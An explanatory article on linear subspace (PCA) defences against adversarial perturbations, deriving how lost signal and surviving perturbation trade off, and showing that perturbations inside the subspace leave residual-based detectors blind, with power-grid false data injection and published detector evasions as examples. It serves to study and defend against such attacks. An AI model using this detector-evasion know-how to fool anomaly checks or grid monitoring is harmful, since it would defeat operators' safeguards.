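# Linear subspace defences against adversarial perturbations: reconstruction error, robustness gain and the size of the subspace

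## What does a projection defence do?

A linear subspace defence protects a machine-learning model against small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. The defender finds a low-dimensional subspace that passes close to a set of clean data, usually with principal component analysis (PCA), and replaces each new input with the nearest point in that subspace. This removes the part of the input that lies outside the subspace, which the defender hopes includes most of the attacker's change. A defender can treat a network's hidden states (the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next) in the same way.

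### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker computes to make a model answer wrongly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave what is probably the best-known example. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and added noise too faint for a person to notice. The network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The noise changed no value in the image by more than 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

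They made the noise with a method they named the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes how changing each entry of the input would affect the network's loss, a number that is large when the answer is wrong. The attacker then moves every entry by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

To say how large a perturbation is, one needs a norm. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so it is a point x in a space of d = 150,528 dimensions, and the perturbation z is another list of the same length. Two norms dominate the literature:

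- The ℓ2 norm, ‖z‖₂ = √(z₁² + … + z_d²), is ordinary straight-line length.
- The ℓ∞ norm, ‖z‖∞, is the largest absolute value of any single entry.

The panda noise has an ℓ∞ size of 0.007. If every entry changes by the full amount, its ℓ2 length is 0.007 × √150,528, or about 2.7. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 2.7 could instead put all of that change into one pixel, so limits in the two norms allow quite different attacks. Orthogonal projection never increases a vector's ℓ2 length, but it can increase its ℓ∞ size. For example, projecting (1, 1) onto the line through the origin and (4, 3) gives (1.12, 0.84).

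Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that such tiny changes matter because they add up. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum w·x, with weights of average size m. Moving each entry of x by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmd, which grows with the number of dimensions d even though each entry still moves by only ε. With ε = 0.007 and d = 150,528, the change is about 1,054 times m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels, and if all the weights have size m, random signs typically shift the sum by only about 2.7 times m. An attack is therefore a very specific direction in a very large space, which gives a defender some reason to think that removing directions might help.

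### Principal component analysis and projection

PCA finds the directions along which a dataset varies most. The four points (9, 7), (7, 9), (1, 3) and (3, 1) form a dataset small enough to work through by hand.

1. Centre the data by subtracting the mean from every point. The mean here is (5, 5), which leaves (4, 2), (2, 4), (−4, −2) and (−2, −4).
2. Form the covariance matrix S = (1/n) Σ xxᵀ, where n is the number of points. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries record how the coordinates vary together. Here both variances are 10 and the covariance between the two coordinates is 8.
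3. Find the eigenvectors of S, the directions v that S only stretches, so that Sv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along v. Sorted by eigenvalue, the unit eigenvectors here are (1, 1)/√2, with λ = 18, and (1, −1)/√2, with λ = 2.
4. Keep the first r eigenvectors. With r = 1, what remains is the diagonal line through the centre of the data.

The line, or in general the r-dimensional subspace that the kept eigenvectors span, is the embedding subspace. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) explain in their review, *Principal component analysis*, that among all subspaces of dimension r, this one minimises the sum of squared distances from the data points to their projections. The best subspace of dimension r + 1 is the best one of dimension r with a single direction added, so a defender can enlarge the subspace one component at a time without starting again. The result depends on the units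 of measurement, since a coordinate recorded in millimetres has a million times the variance of the same coordinate in metres. This matters less for images than for mixed sensor data, because pixels share a unit.

V is the d × r matrix whose columns are the kept eigenvectors. For a centred point x, the vector Vᵀx contains its r coordinates within the subspace. Multiplying Vᵀx by V places the point back in the original space, and the two steps together are the orthogonal projection P = VVᵀ. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once. The complementary projection Q = I − P gives the component of a point orthogonal to the subspace. Since x = Px + Qx and the two parts are orthogonal, Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖x‖² = ‖Px‖² + ‖Qx‖² in the ℓ2 norm. The reconstruction error is ‖Qx‖².

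In the toy example every entry of P is ½. The centred point x = (4, 2) has the single coordinate 6/√2, about 4.24, in the subspace, and its projection Px is (3, 3). Projection removes Qx = (1, −1), so the reconstruction error, the squared length of Qx, is 2. The squared lengths of Px and Qx, 18 and 2, add up to 20, the squared length of x.

Explained variance measures the same loss over a whole dataset. It is the sum of the r largest eigenvalues divided by the sum of all d, here 18/20, or 90%. The discarded eigenvalues add up to the average reconstruction error, here 2. In one of Jolliffe and Cadima's real datasets, nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth, two components account for over 95% of the variance. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) keeps 99% of the variance of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten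 digits, with 331 of its 784 dimensions. There is no agreed cut-off for how much variance to keep. Seventy per cent is common in general data analysis, and Jolliffe and Cadima call it subjective. Because explained variance is an average, an unusual but clean input can lose far more than it suggests.

### Three ways to use the subspace

Suppose an attacker adds z = (1, −1) to the clean point (4, 2), which moves it to (5, 1). This is the defender's best case, because z points exactly along the direction that the projection discards.

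A defender who can retrain the classifier can train a new one on the r coordinates Vᵀx. The clean and perturbed points both have the coordinate 4.24, so the new classifier must give them the same answer. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) describes a recent version in which PCA turns the image into r numbers and a small network learns to classify from those numbers alone. Bhagoji and colleagues also retrained the classifier on transformed data in their early defence.

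Often the classifier already exists and takes all d numbers as input. The defender then projects the input, maps it back to the original space, adds the mean back and passes the result to the classifier. Both toy points reach the classifier as (3, 3) in centred coordinates. The projection has removed the attack and a little of the clean point, and the classifier receives inputs slightly unlike those it was trained on. Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, gave reconstructed photographs to an existing network in this way. They used a method from *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2019), which computes the components from the rows of each single image. This avoids a very large computation, but the attacked image then helps to determine its own subspace.

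More usually, the defender fits the subspace to clean data beforehand, and the defence can fail if that data is contaminated. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies projection to controllers in mobile-phone networks to defend against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a planted trigger in the input. The defence recovered 99.9% of performance against one attack when the subspace was fitted to trusted measurements. Recovery fell to zero when the defender instead used a data stream that the attacker had contaminated at a rate of 10%, because the subspace then included the attack's directions.

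The remaining option is to leave the input unchanged and flag it if the residual Qx is too large. Each clean toy point has a reconstruction error of 2, while the perturbed point (5, 1) has an error of 8, so a threshold of 4 would catch it. Statisticians have long used the last few components to find outliers. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) computes the same error on a network's internal features to recognise inputs unlike the training data. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on self-driving systems, uses kernel PCA, which applies a non-linear map to the data before looking for a linear subspace. Detection does less than repair, since someone still has to decide what to do with the flagged input. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) calls detection inherently weaker than defence.

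All of these defences assume that clean data lie near a low-dimensional subspace and that attacks push inputs away from it. Chen, Li and Zhang (2021) state both assumptions in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-Loop Control*, where they also project inside the network. They split the data space into a subspace that contains the clean data and the orthogonal complement of that subspace, and they assume that the harmful part of a perturbation lies mainly in the complement. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier concluded that the models they studied behave reasonably only on a "very thin manifold" around the training data, a manifold being a surface that may curve. Gupte and colleagues describe a popular hypothesis that adversarial images lie orthogonal to the manifold of natural images, where a network's decisions are most sensitive.

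A projection defence assumes that clean data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace and that adversarial perturbations lie mostly outside it. The explained variance from PCA tests the first assumption, although a flat subspace needs more dimensions than a curved surface to hold the same data. PCA can't test the second, because it uses only clean data, which contain no information about what an attacker will do.

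### What the attacker knows

What an attacker will do depends partly on whether the attacker knows about the defence. Let f be the undefended classifier and L its loss. In an oblivious attack, the attacker chooses z, within the size limit, to make L(f(x + z)) as large as possible, and the defender then projects the result. In an adaptive attack, the attacker makes L(f(P(x + z))) as large as possible, so the projection is part of the calculation from the start. (If the defender has retrained, the adaptive attacker uses the new classifier in place of f.)

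An oblivious attacker may have every weight of f and all the training data, and lack only the knowledge that inputs are projected before they reach f. A black-box attacker, by contrast, can do little more than send queries and read the answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the system and classes adaptive attacks as white-box.

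The distinction matters because, in their account, the field has repeatedly published defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks. They ask for adaptive tests of every new defence, in which the attacker knows how the defence works. Such a test takes little extra work for a linear projection, because P is a fixed matrix and the attacker can treat it as one more layer of the network and compute gradients through it. Robust accuracy, the share of correct answers under attack, therefore means little unless we know which kind of attack was used.

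Projection removes detail from inputs even when there is no attack. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* argues that this is a problem for image classifiers, which need detailed information about their inputs. A larger subspace preserves more of that detail. Because the subspaces are nested, adding a component never increases the reconstruction error of any point. On MNIST, 331 components retain 99% of the variance, and all 784 reduce the error to zero.

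## How do lost signal and surviving perturbation add up as the subspace grows?

Each component that restores detail of the clean input also lets through any part of the perturbation along the same direction. The total squared error is the squared size of the lost signal plus that of the surviving perturbation, with no other terms.

### The error identity

The defender wants x, receives x + z and outputs P(x + z). Writing x as Px + Qx shows how the output differs from what the defender wanted:

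P(x + z) − x = Px + Pz − Px − Qx = Pz − Qx

The output contains Pz, the surviving perturbation, and it lacks Qx, the detail that projection removed. Its squared distance from x is therefore

‖P(x + z) − x‖² = ‖Pz‖² + ‖Qx‖² − 2(Pz)·(Qx)

The last term is always zero, because Pz lies inside the subspace and Qx is orthogonal to it. In symbols, (Pz)·(Qx) = zᵀP(I − P)x = zᵀ(P − P²)x, and P² = P. This leaves

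‖P(x + z) − x‖² = ‖Qx‖² + ‖Pz‖²

The argument makes no assumption about z, so the identity holds both for random noise and for an attack computed from x by someone who knows P.

With no defence, the error is ‖z‖² = ‖Pz‖² + ‖Qz‖². The surviving perturbation, ‖Pz‖², is also part of the error after projection, so it cancels when we subtract one error from the other. Projection therefore reduces the error by ‖Qz‖² − ‖Qx‖², and it helps exactly when it removes more perturbation than signal.

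The toy example from the previous section shows how demanding this condition is. Projection removes all of the perturbation (1, −1) but leaves the clean point (4, 2) with a reconstruction error of 2. The undefended error is also 2, so projection gives no net benefit even when the perturbation lies in the direction easiest to defend against. If the attacker doubles the perturbation to (2, −2), the undefended error rises to 8 and the defended error stays at 2. If the attacker instead uses (1, 1), which lies along the subspace, projection returns (4, 4) and doubles the error from 2 to 4.

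For a classifier retrained on projected points, the natural reference is Px rather than x, and the squared distance between P(x + z) and Px is ‖Pz‖². By that measure, a smaller subspace is never worse. The lost signal still matters because the classifier has less information to work with, but this distance doesn't include that loss. The identity fits best when the defender passes the reconstructed input to an existing classifier.

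Since ‖Qz‖² can't exceed ‖z‖², projection can't bring an attacked input closer to x unless the perturbation z is longer than Qx. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, ‖z‖² is at most dε², so the mean squared reconstruction error per pixel has to be below ε². For the panda image, where ε = 0.007, the projection would have to reproduce clean photographs with a root-mean-square error of at most about one step of an 8-bit file. If the pixels have a standard deviation of 0.25 in the same units, a subspace that captures 99% of the variance leaves a typical error of 0.025 per pixel, more than three times ε. The projected image would then be further from the clean photograph than the attacked image was. It might still be easier to classify, because a network is more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

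Some of the theory behind these defences leaves out the lost signal. Chen and colleagues assume in their proof that clean data lie exactly in the subspace, so that Qx = 0. They conclude that the defence becomes more effective as r decreases, and correctly note that the surviving perturbation vanishes as r approaches zero. But at r = 0 the projection replaces every input with the data mean. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, state that projection never moves a perturbed input further from a clean point that lies in the subspace. This is the special case of the identity with no reconstruction error. In the earlier paper's experiments, the linear subspace left out 1% of the variance, so the omitted reconstruction error was small but not zero.

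### Adding one component at a time

Let v₁, …, v_d be the principal components in order of variance. The clean variance λᵢ is the average of (vᵢ·x)² over the data, and the perturbation energy τᵢ is the average of (vᵢ·z)². Averaging the identity gives the expected error of a subspace with r components:

E(r) = (λᵣ₊₁ + … + λ_d) + (τ₁ + … + τᵣ)

When the defender adds component i, the lost signal falls by λᵢ and the surviving perturbation rises by τᵢ, so the expected error changes by τᵢ − λᵢ. Adding the component therefore reduces the error only if λᵢ exceeds τᵢ, meaning that clean data vary along it more than the perturbation does.

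The table gives the expected error for five components with clean variances 16, 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.04, under three ways of distributing a perturbation with a total energy of 2.5 among them. In the "even" column, each component receives 0.5. In the "late" column, the components receive 0, 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.5, in that order. In the "first" column, the first component receives all 2.5.

| r | Explained variance | Lost signal | Error, even | Error, late | Error, first |
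|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.2% | 5.29 | 5.79 | 5.29 | 7.79 |
| 2 | 93.9% | 1.29 | 2.29 | 1.29 | 3.79 |
| 3 | 98.6% | 0.29 | 1.79 | 0.39 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.04 | 2.04 | 1.04 | 2.54 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

With five components the projection changes nothing, so the bottom row is the undefended error. When the perturbation's energy is spread evenly, the third component recovers 1 unit of signal and admits 0.5 units of perturbation, while the fourth recovers only 0.25 units of signal and admits the same amount of perturbation. The best r is therefore 3, where projection reduces the error by 28%. The best r is also 3 when the energy is mostly on the later components, but the reduction is 84%, because clean data hardly vary along those components. When all the energy is on the first component, no projection gives a lower error than r = 5, because every smaller subspace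 that includes the first component admits the whole attack and also loses some signal.

The error curve can have more than one dip. If the perturbation energies τᵢ are 0, 0, 1.1, 0 and 1.4, the error is 1.29 at r = 2, rises to 1.39 at r = 3 and falls to 1.14 at r = 4. A defender who stopped at the first increase would miss the best subspace. The rule τᵢ > λᵢ only determines whether adding component i raises the error. Stopping just before τᵢ first exceeds λᵢ is guaranteed to give the best r only if τᵢ stays above λᵢ from then on.

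Explained variance, the usual way to choose r, depends only on the λᵢ and ignores the perturbation. A 99% rule therefore picks r = 4 in all three cases, and would do so whatever the attacker did. Suppose the perturbation's energy is spread evenly, with 0.02 in each component. The best choice is then r = 5, which leaves the input unchanged. If the attacker makes the perturbation four times as long, its energy grows by a factor of 16, to 0.32 per component, and the best r falls to 3. Chen and colleagues' experiments illustrate the problem, because they used the same 1% rule to fit the linear subspace for attacks of sizes 2, 4 and 8.

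For images, the best r should fall roughly as a power of the perturbation's length, ε. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, a study of image-generating diffusion models, note that the variances of natural images decay as a power law. If λᵢ is proportional to i⁻ᵃ and the perturbation is spread evenly across the components, the best r is proportional to ε^(−2/a). With a = 2, doubling the length of the perturbation halves the best r, whereas a rule that keeps a fixed percentage of the variance gives the same r for both lengths.

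One argument for the percentage rule is that the defender knows the λᵢ but usually doesn't know the τᵢ. An estimate of the τᵢ from past attacks would help only until the attacker changed method.

### Random noise and the worst case

The surviving perturbation is easiest to predict when it is random noise. If the noise z has average squared length ε² and no preferred direction, each of the d directions receives an expected energy of ε²/d, so a subspace of r dimensions keeps rε²/d, or a fraction r/d of the total. On MNIST, the 331 components that hold 99% of the variance would keep 42% of the noise energy.

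Denoising methods rely on this ratio. In *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks*, Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2018) give it as the standard result for projection onto a subspace and warn that the error rises if the subspace misses part of the image. They also prove a similar rate, up to constants and logarithmic factors, for neural networks that compress an image into r numbers and rebuild it. In *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising*, Yan, Lai and Liao (2026) extend the analysis to data on a curved surface. For a surface of dimension r in a space of dimension d, noise along the surface leaves an error of order r/d times the noise energy, which is negligible when r is much smaller than d. Both results assume random noise that does not depend on the image.

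An attacker has no reason to spread the perturbation evenly. With an ℓ2 limit of ε, the attacker can choose any z of length ε inside the subspace, so that Pz = z and all of the energy survives. This holds for any r ≥ 1. A one-dimensional subspace of MNIST's 784-dimensional space therefore keeps on average 1/784 of the energy of random noise, but all of the energy of the worst perturbation. The ratio between the worst case and the average is d/r, which grows as the subspace shrinks, so results on random noise overstate safety most for the smallest subspaces.

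The worst-case error for a clean point x is ‖Qx‖² + ε², which is never below the undefended ε². No projection with r ≥ 1 therefore improves on leaving the input alone, as measured by worst-case ℓ2 distance. A classifier may still benefit, because an attacker needs to change its answer, and perturbations within the subspace may be poor at doing so.

An ℓ∞ limit favours the defender slightly more. The attacker can change each entry by at most ε, so the perturbation's energy is at most dε², and the share that can fall inside the subspace depends on the subspace's orientation relative to the pixel axes. For a single component v, the most that can survive is ε²(|v₁| + … + |v_d|)². This is the full dε² if v has equal weight on every pixel, but only ε², a share of 1/d, if all its weight is on one pixel. For a component pointing in a random direction, the share is about 2/π, or 64%, and it doesn't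 shrink as d grows, whereas the surviving share of random noise does.

The r/d share is also the right baseline for claims that attacks lie outside the data's subspace. Chen and colleagues contrast such attacks with random perturbations, whose parts inside and outside the subspace they describe as being on the same scale. This is accurate only if r is a sizeable fraction of d. With r = 10 and d = 784, almost 99% of the energy of random noise also lies outside the subspace. If an attack had 95% of its energy outside, the share that survived would be about four times as large as for random noise.

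### Scaling components instead of dropping them

Projection treats each component as all or nothing. A softer defence multiplies component i by a factor gᵢ between 0 and 1. For one component, let a = vᵢ·x be the clean coordinate and b = vᵢ·z the perturbation's coordinate. The defender outputs g(a + b), and the error is g(a + b) − a = gb − (1 − g)a. Its average square is

(1 − g)²λ + g²τ − 2g(1 − g)c

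where c is the average of ab. If the perturbation is uncorrelated with the clean data, c is zero. Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero then gives gτ = (1 − g)λ, so the best factor is

g = λ/(λ + τ)

and the remaining error is λτ/(λ + τ).

Engineers call this the Wiener filter, after work from the 1940s. *BMND* (2026), a paper on image denoising, derives it the same way, dropping the cross terms because signal and noise are uncorrelated. Wang and Pehlevan apply the formula to every principal component with a common noise variance σ², which they describe as a threshold between signal and noise. The filter leaves components with λ far above σ² almost unchanged and nearly removes those with λ far below it. Hard projection resembles the filter when few components lie near the threshold. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) supports this with a theorem that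 projection onto the principal components approximates the best linear denoiser if the noise is small and independent of the signal.

In the five-component example with even energy, the scaling factors are 0.97, 0.89, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.07. The expected error is 1.47, compared with 1.79 for the best projection. Scaling can at most halve the error. The best all-or-nothing choice for each component gives an error of min(λ, τ), and scaling gives λτ/(λ + τ), which is never less than half of that.

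Scaling also removes the need to choose r, because under the filter's assumptions every new component reduces the error, even if only slightly, from λ to λτ/(λ + τ). The defender can still limit the number of components, for example to save computation, and *Optimal Linear Baseline Models for Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) treats denoising under such a limit.

Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026), in *Precise Performance of Linear Denoisers in the Proportional Regime*, give the general matrix form, (Σ + Σz)⁻¹Σ, where Σ is the covariance of the clean data and Σz that of the noise. They also show that, under some conditions on the noise, a linear denoiser trained on n samples of d-dimensional Gaussian data has n/(n − d) times the optimal error. The error is therefore twice the optimum when n = 2d. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images and 784 dimensions, the formula gives an error just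 over 1% above the optimum, so a shortage of data isn't the main difficulty there.

The main difficulty is the assumption that c = 0. An attacker computes z from x, and an effective z tends to oppose x. If a classifier answers according to the sign of w·x, the attacker changes a correct answer by pushing w·x past zero. Along w, the perturbation therefore has the opposite sign to the clean point for every correctly classified input, so the correlation is negative. A negative c increases the total error, and the increase is largest for the intermediate factors that made scaling attractive.

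The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that c is at least −√(λτ). At that limit the error becomes ((1 − g)√λ + g√τ)². In the example with even energy, the error of the scaled defence rises from 1.47 to 2.40, close to the undefended 2.5. The error of the hard projection with r = 3 stays at 1.79 because its factors are all 0 or 1, so g(1 − g) is zero and c has no effect.

Against an attacker who has fixed energies τᵢ but can choose any correlation, the best scaling keeps a component whole if λᵢ exceeds τᵢ and drops it otherwise. This reverses the usual preference for soft methods. The expression inside the square is linear in g, going from √λ at g = 0 to √τ at g = 1, so its minimum is at one end. A defender who knew the correlation could choose g to suit it, but the attacker can change the correlation.

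### Thresholds for random noise

Statisticians have a more developed theory of how many components to keep when the data are noisy, based on the singular values of the data matrix. For centred data, the variance along a component is its squared singular value divided by the number of points, so a threshold on singular values is a rule for choosing r.

Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, assume that a large matrix is the sum of a low-rank signal and white noise, meaning independent entries with the same variance σ². For an n-by-n matrix, they recommend discarding every singular value below (4/√3)√n σ, about 2.309√n σ. Like the component rule, the derivation compares the squared error from dropping a component with the squared error from keeping it. If s is a singular value of the signal in units of √n σ, dropping the component adds an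 error of s², and keeping it adds 2 + 3/s². The two errors are equal at s² = 3. Noise inflates the observed singular value to s + 1/s, which is 4/√3 when s = √3.

If the statistician knew the component's true direction in advance, keeping it would add an error of only 1, and the condition for keeping it would be s² > 1, which is the rule λ > τ again. The rest of the error arises because Gavish and Donoho estimate the direction from noisy data, and the noise rotates it. For a square matrix, the signal energy must therefore be three times as large to justify keeping a component. The gap closes as the number of data points grows. Gavish and Donoho's equation for other matrix shapes gives a cut-off of s² = 1.05 for 60,000 points in 784 dimensions. A defender who fits the subspace to clean data avoids this extra error, so λ > τ is the relevant comparison.

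Their results also show the risk of choosing r by eye, which is commonly done by plotting the singular values in decreasing order and cutting at the "elbow", where the curve flattens. For a square matrix the elbow is near 2√n σ, the largest singular value that noise alone produces. A component just above it has s close to 1, so keeping it adds about 5 to the error, while dropping it adds about 1. Even truncating at the true rank has a worst-case error of 5 per component, compared with 3 for the recommended threshold and 2 for the best possible shrinkage, the subject of *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values* (2014).

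*ScreeNOT* (Donoho, Gavish and Romanov, 2020) extends the threshold to noise with correlated entries. In one simulation, a 500-by-500 matrix has a signal with singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1. Keeping three components gives the smallest error, although the signal has four. The method finds a suitable threshold using only the observed singular values and a loose upper bound on the signal's rank, so it does not require the noise's covariance.

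These methods are not suited to choosing a defence's r, because they estimate the noise from data that contain it, and a defender's training matrix is clean. Gavish and Donoho's version for unknown σ sets the threshold at 2.858 times the median singular value of a square matrix, because most singular values of a low-rank signal in noise come from the noise. In a clean training matrix, the median singular value measures fine detail in the images, so a threshold based on it would have no connection with the τᵢ. The theory also assumes that the noise is independent of the signal and spread over many directions. An attack along the first principal component would survive, because all of these thresholds are designed to keep the component with the largest singular value.

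## Why does a perturbation inside the subspace look like clean data?

Projection does not remove an attack along the first principal component. The attack also leaves the residual Qx unchanged, so a defender who uses the residual to flag suspicious inputs instead of repairing them does no better against it.

### The argument

1. The defender receives y = x + z and splits it into the projection Py and the residual Qy.
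2. Both operations are linear, so Py = Px + Pz and Qy = Qx + Qz.
3. If z lies inside the subspace, then Pz = z and Qz = 0. The projection is therefore Px + z, which contains the whole attack, and the residual is Qx, exactly as it was for the clean point.
4. A rule that uses only the residual has the same input with or without the attack, so it gives the same answer.

The fourth step holds for both a simple threshold and a neural network trained on residuals. A threshold that flags 5% of clean points still flags 5% of them after a perturbation inside the subspace, which is no better than flagging inputs at random.

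The size of z does not affect the residual. In the toy example, the clean point (4, 2) keeps its residual of (1, −1) whether the attacker adds (1, 1) or (100, 100).

Repair fails for the same reason. Chen and colleagues (2021) correct each hidden state y by subtracting Qy/(1 + c), where c is a penalty on large corrections. If z lies inside the subspace, this subtracts the same amount from x and x + z, so the corrected points still differ by z. In *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that if a network has many layers and each only rotates its input, the part of the perturbation outside the subspace shrinks from layer to layer, while the part inside keeps its full length.

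Some perturbations would escape any detector. Adding (−6, −6) to (4, 2) gives (−2, −4), which is another of the four original data points, so a defender can't flag the result without flagging clean data. But this perturbation is large, with a length of about 8.5 compared with about 4.5 for the clean point. The argument shows that the residual can't be used to detect an attack inside the subspace, but not that a small attack of this kind can change a classifier's output.

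In practice the attacker has more room than the subspace alone, because most detectors compare only the length of the residual with a threshold. The squared length after an attack is

‖Q(x + z)‖² = ‖Qx‖² + 2(Qx)·(Qz) + ‖Qz‖²

and the middle term can be negative. The perturbation (−2, 2) lies entirely outside the toy subspace, but it moves (4, 2) to (2, 4), which is also a clean point with an error of 2. It reverses the direction of the residual and leaves its length alone.

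### A larger subspace hides more directions

The perturbations that leave the residual exactly unchanged are those in the embedding subspace, which has r dimensions. Each added component makes one more direction undetectable. On MNIST, a subspace of 331 components leaves 453 dimensions in which a perturbation changes the residual. At r = d, no such dimensions remain, so every perturbation is undetectable.

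When a defence keeps a fixed share of the variance, the size of the subspace in which it can't detect perturbations can vary widely between layers of the same network. Chen, Wang and colleagues kept 99% of the variance in the hidden states of OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The main subspace had 191 of 2,048 dimensions (9%) at the first layer and 549 (27%) at the sixth.

Enlarging the subspace shrinks clean residuals, which makes a perturbation outside the subspace easier to detect. In the earlier five-component example, a perturbation of length 0.6 along the fifth component raises the average reconstruction error from 1.29 to 1.65 when r = 2, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. When r = 4, the average rises from 0.04 to 0.40. When r = 5, the perturbation has no effect on the error. A detector with a large subspace is therefore very sensitive to perturbations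 in a few directions but can't detect them in any others, so it works only against attackers who don't know which directions those are.

### False readings in power grids

Engineers who monitor electricity grids met the same problem before it came up for neural networks. A control centre uses readings from m meters to estimate n unknown quantities, such as the voltage angle at each point of the grid. In the simplest model the readings are y = Hs + e, where s is the list of unknowns, H is a fixed matrix that depends on the wiring, and e is meter noise. The centre finds the estimate ŝ that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the length of the residual y − Hŝ exceeds a threshold. If the noise is normally distributed and each entry of the residual is divided by the standard deviation of its meter's noise, the squared length of the residual follows a chi-square distribution with m −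 n degrees of freedom, so the centre can set the threshold to give any false-alarm rate.

If all meters are equally accurate, Hŝ = Py, where y is the vector of readings and P = H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace that the columns of H span. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) also writes the residual as the identity matrix minus a projection, applied to the readings. An attacker who adds Hc to the readings adds a vector inside this subspace, so the residual stays the same while the estimate moves from ŝ to ŝ + c. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved this in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009), including for meters of unequal accuracy.

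If two meters measuring the same voltage read 10.1 and 9.9, the best estimate is 10 and the residual is (0.1, −0.1). If an attacker adds 3 to both readings, the estimate becomes 13 but the residual doesn't change. The residual test misses the attack because it only checks whether the meters agree.

Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on standard test grids. In the largest, with 1,122 meters, an attacker needed to control only 10 meters in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity. An attacker who controlled a random 30% of the meters could construct some undetectable attack about 60% of the time in that grid and about 10% of the time in a smaller one. The attacker must know H and be able to alter readings, both of which Liu and colleagues describe as difficult.

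Later papers assume the blind spot exists. *AC False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2024) extends it to the more accurate non-linear model of the grid, and *PowerFDNet* (2022) trains a neural network to look for false data that pass the residual test.

The grid attacker can change a few readings by any amount, whereas an attacker on an image classifier can usually change every pixel but only slightly. The algebra is the same for both, but for images a useful perturbation inside the subspace must also be small.

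### Detectors built on the last components

In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) observed that adversarial images put unusual weight on the last principal components, and used this to detect them. They first whitened each image, dividing its coordinate on component i by √λᵢ, the standard deviation of clean data along that component. Whitening turns a tiny excess in pixel terms into a large one where clean data hardly vary. Their score was the variance of the whitened coordinates from the 700th of 784 onwards for MNIST, and from the 2,500th of 3,072 onwards for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

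They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Against the fast gradient sign method, the detector reached 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Against attacks that take many small steps, it reached 100% on MNIST and between 92% and 93% on the other two. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports the same excess on low-variance components, both for adversarial examples and for images from an unrelated dataset.

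Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their detector by searching for adversarial images whose score stayed within one standard deviation of the clean average. The search found none on MNIST and failed for 92% of the images on CIFAR-10. The MNIST result is weaker evidence for the detector than it seems, because the MNIST score depends only on the last 85 coordinates. It is therefore a function of the residual for r = 699, and any change within the first 699 components does not affect it.

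Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that such attacks exist. While testing the stricter defence of Bhagoji and colleagues, in which the classifier receives only the first components, they generated adversarial images that differed from the originals only in those components. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector missed these images, so the earlier attempts had failed because of the search method.

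Carlini and Wagner also explained the perfect scores on MNIST. The digits sit in the middle of the image, so pixels near the border are almost always zero, and the last 74 principal components contribute less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Ordinary attacks make some border pixels slightly positive, and whitening then divides a small number by one that is almost zero. This probably explains why every fast-gradient-sign digit in Hendrycks and Gimpel's results scored more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average.

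On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images, even when the attack didn't take the detector into account. This conflicts with the AUROC of over 92% in the earlier paper. The results probably differ because Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, and a smaller perturbation changes every component less.

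Carlini and Wagner had a similar result for a detector that applies PCA to a network's hidden layers. The detector is a chain of classifiers, one per layer, and accepts an input only if every classifier does. Its designers had reported that the first classifier caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, it caught 62% on MNIST with 37% false alarms, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with 40% false alarms. The whole chain rejected over 90% of clean images on both datasets. This attack was also oblivious, so the detector failed even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

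### Attacks on reconstruction error

A detector can replace the linear projection with a neural network that compresses and rebuilds each input, and measure the reconstruction error as the distance between the input and the rebuilt version. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried this on MNIST and reached an AUROC of 96.2%. Their network passed each digit through ten neurons and also used the classifier's output. The inputs that such a network rebuilds well form a curved set instead of a flat subspace, so an attacker can't find them with linear algebra but can still search for them.

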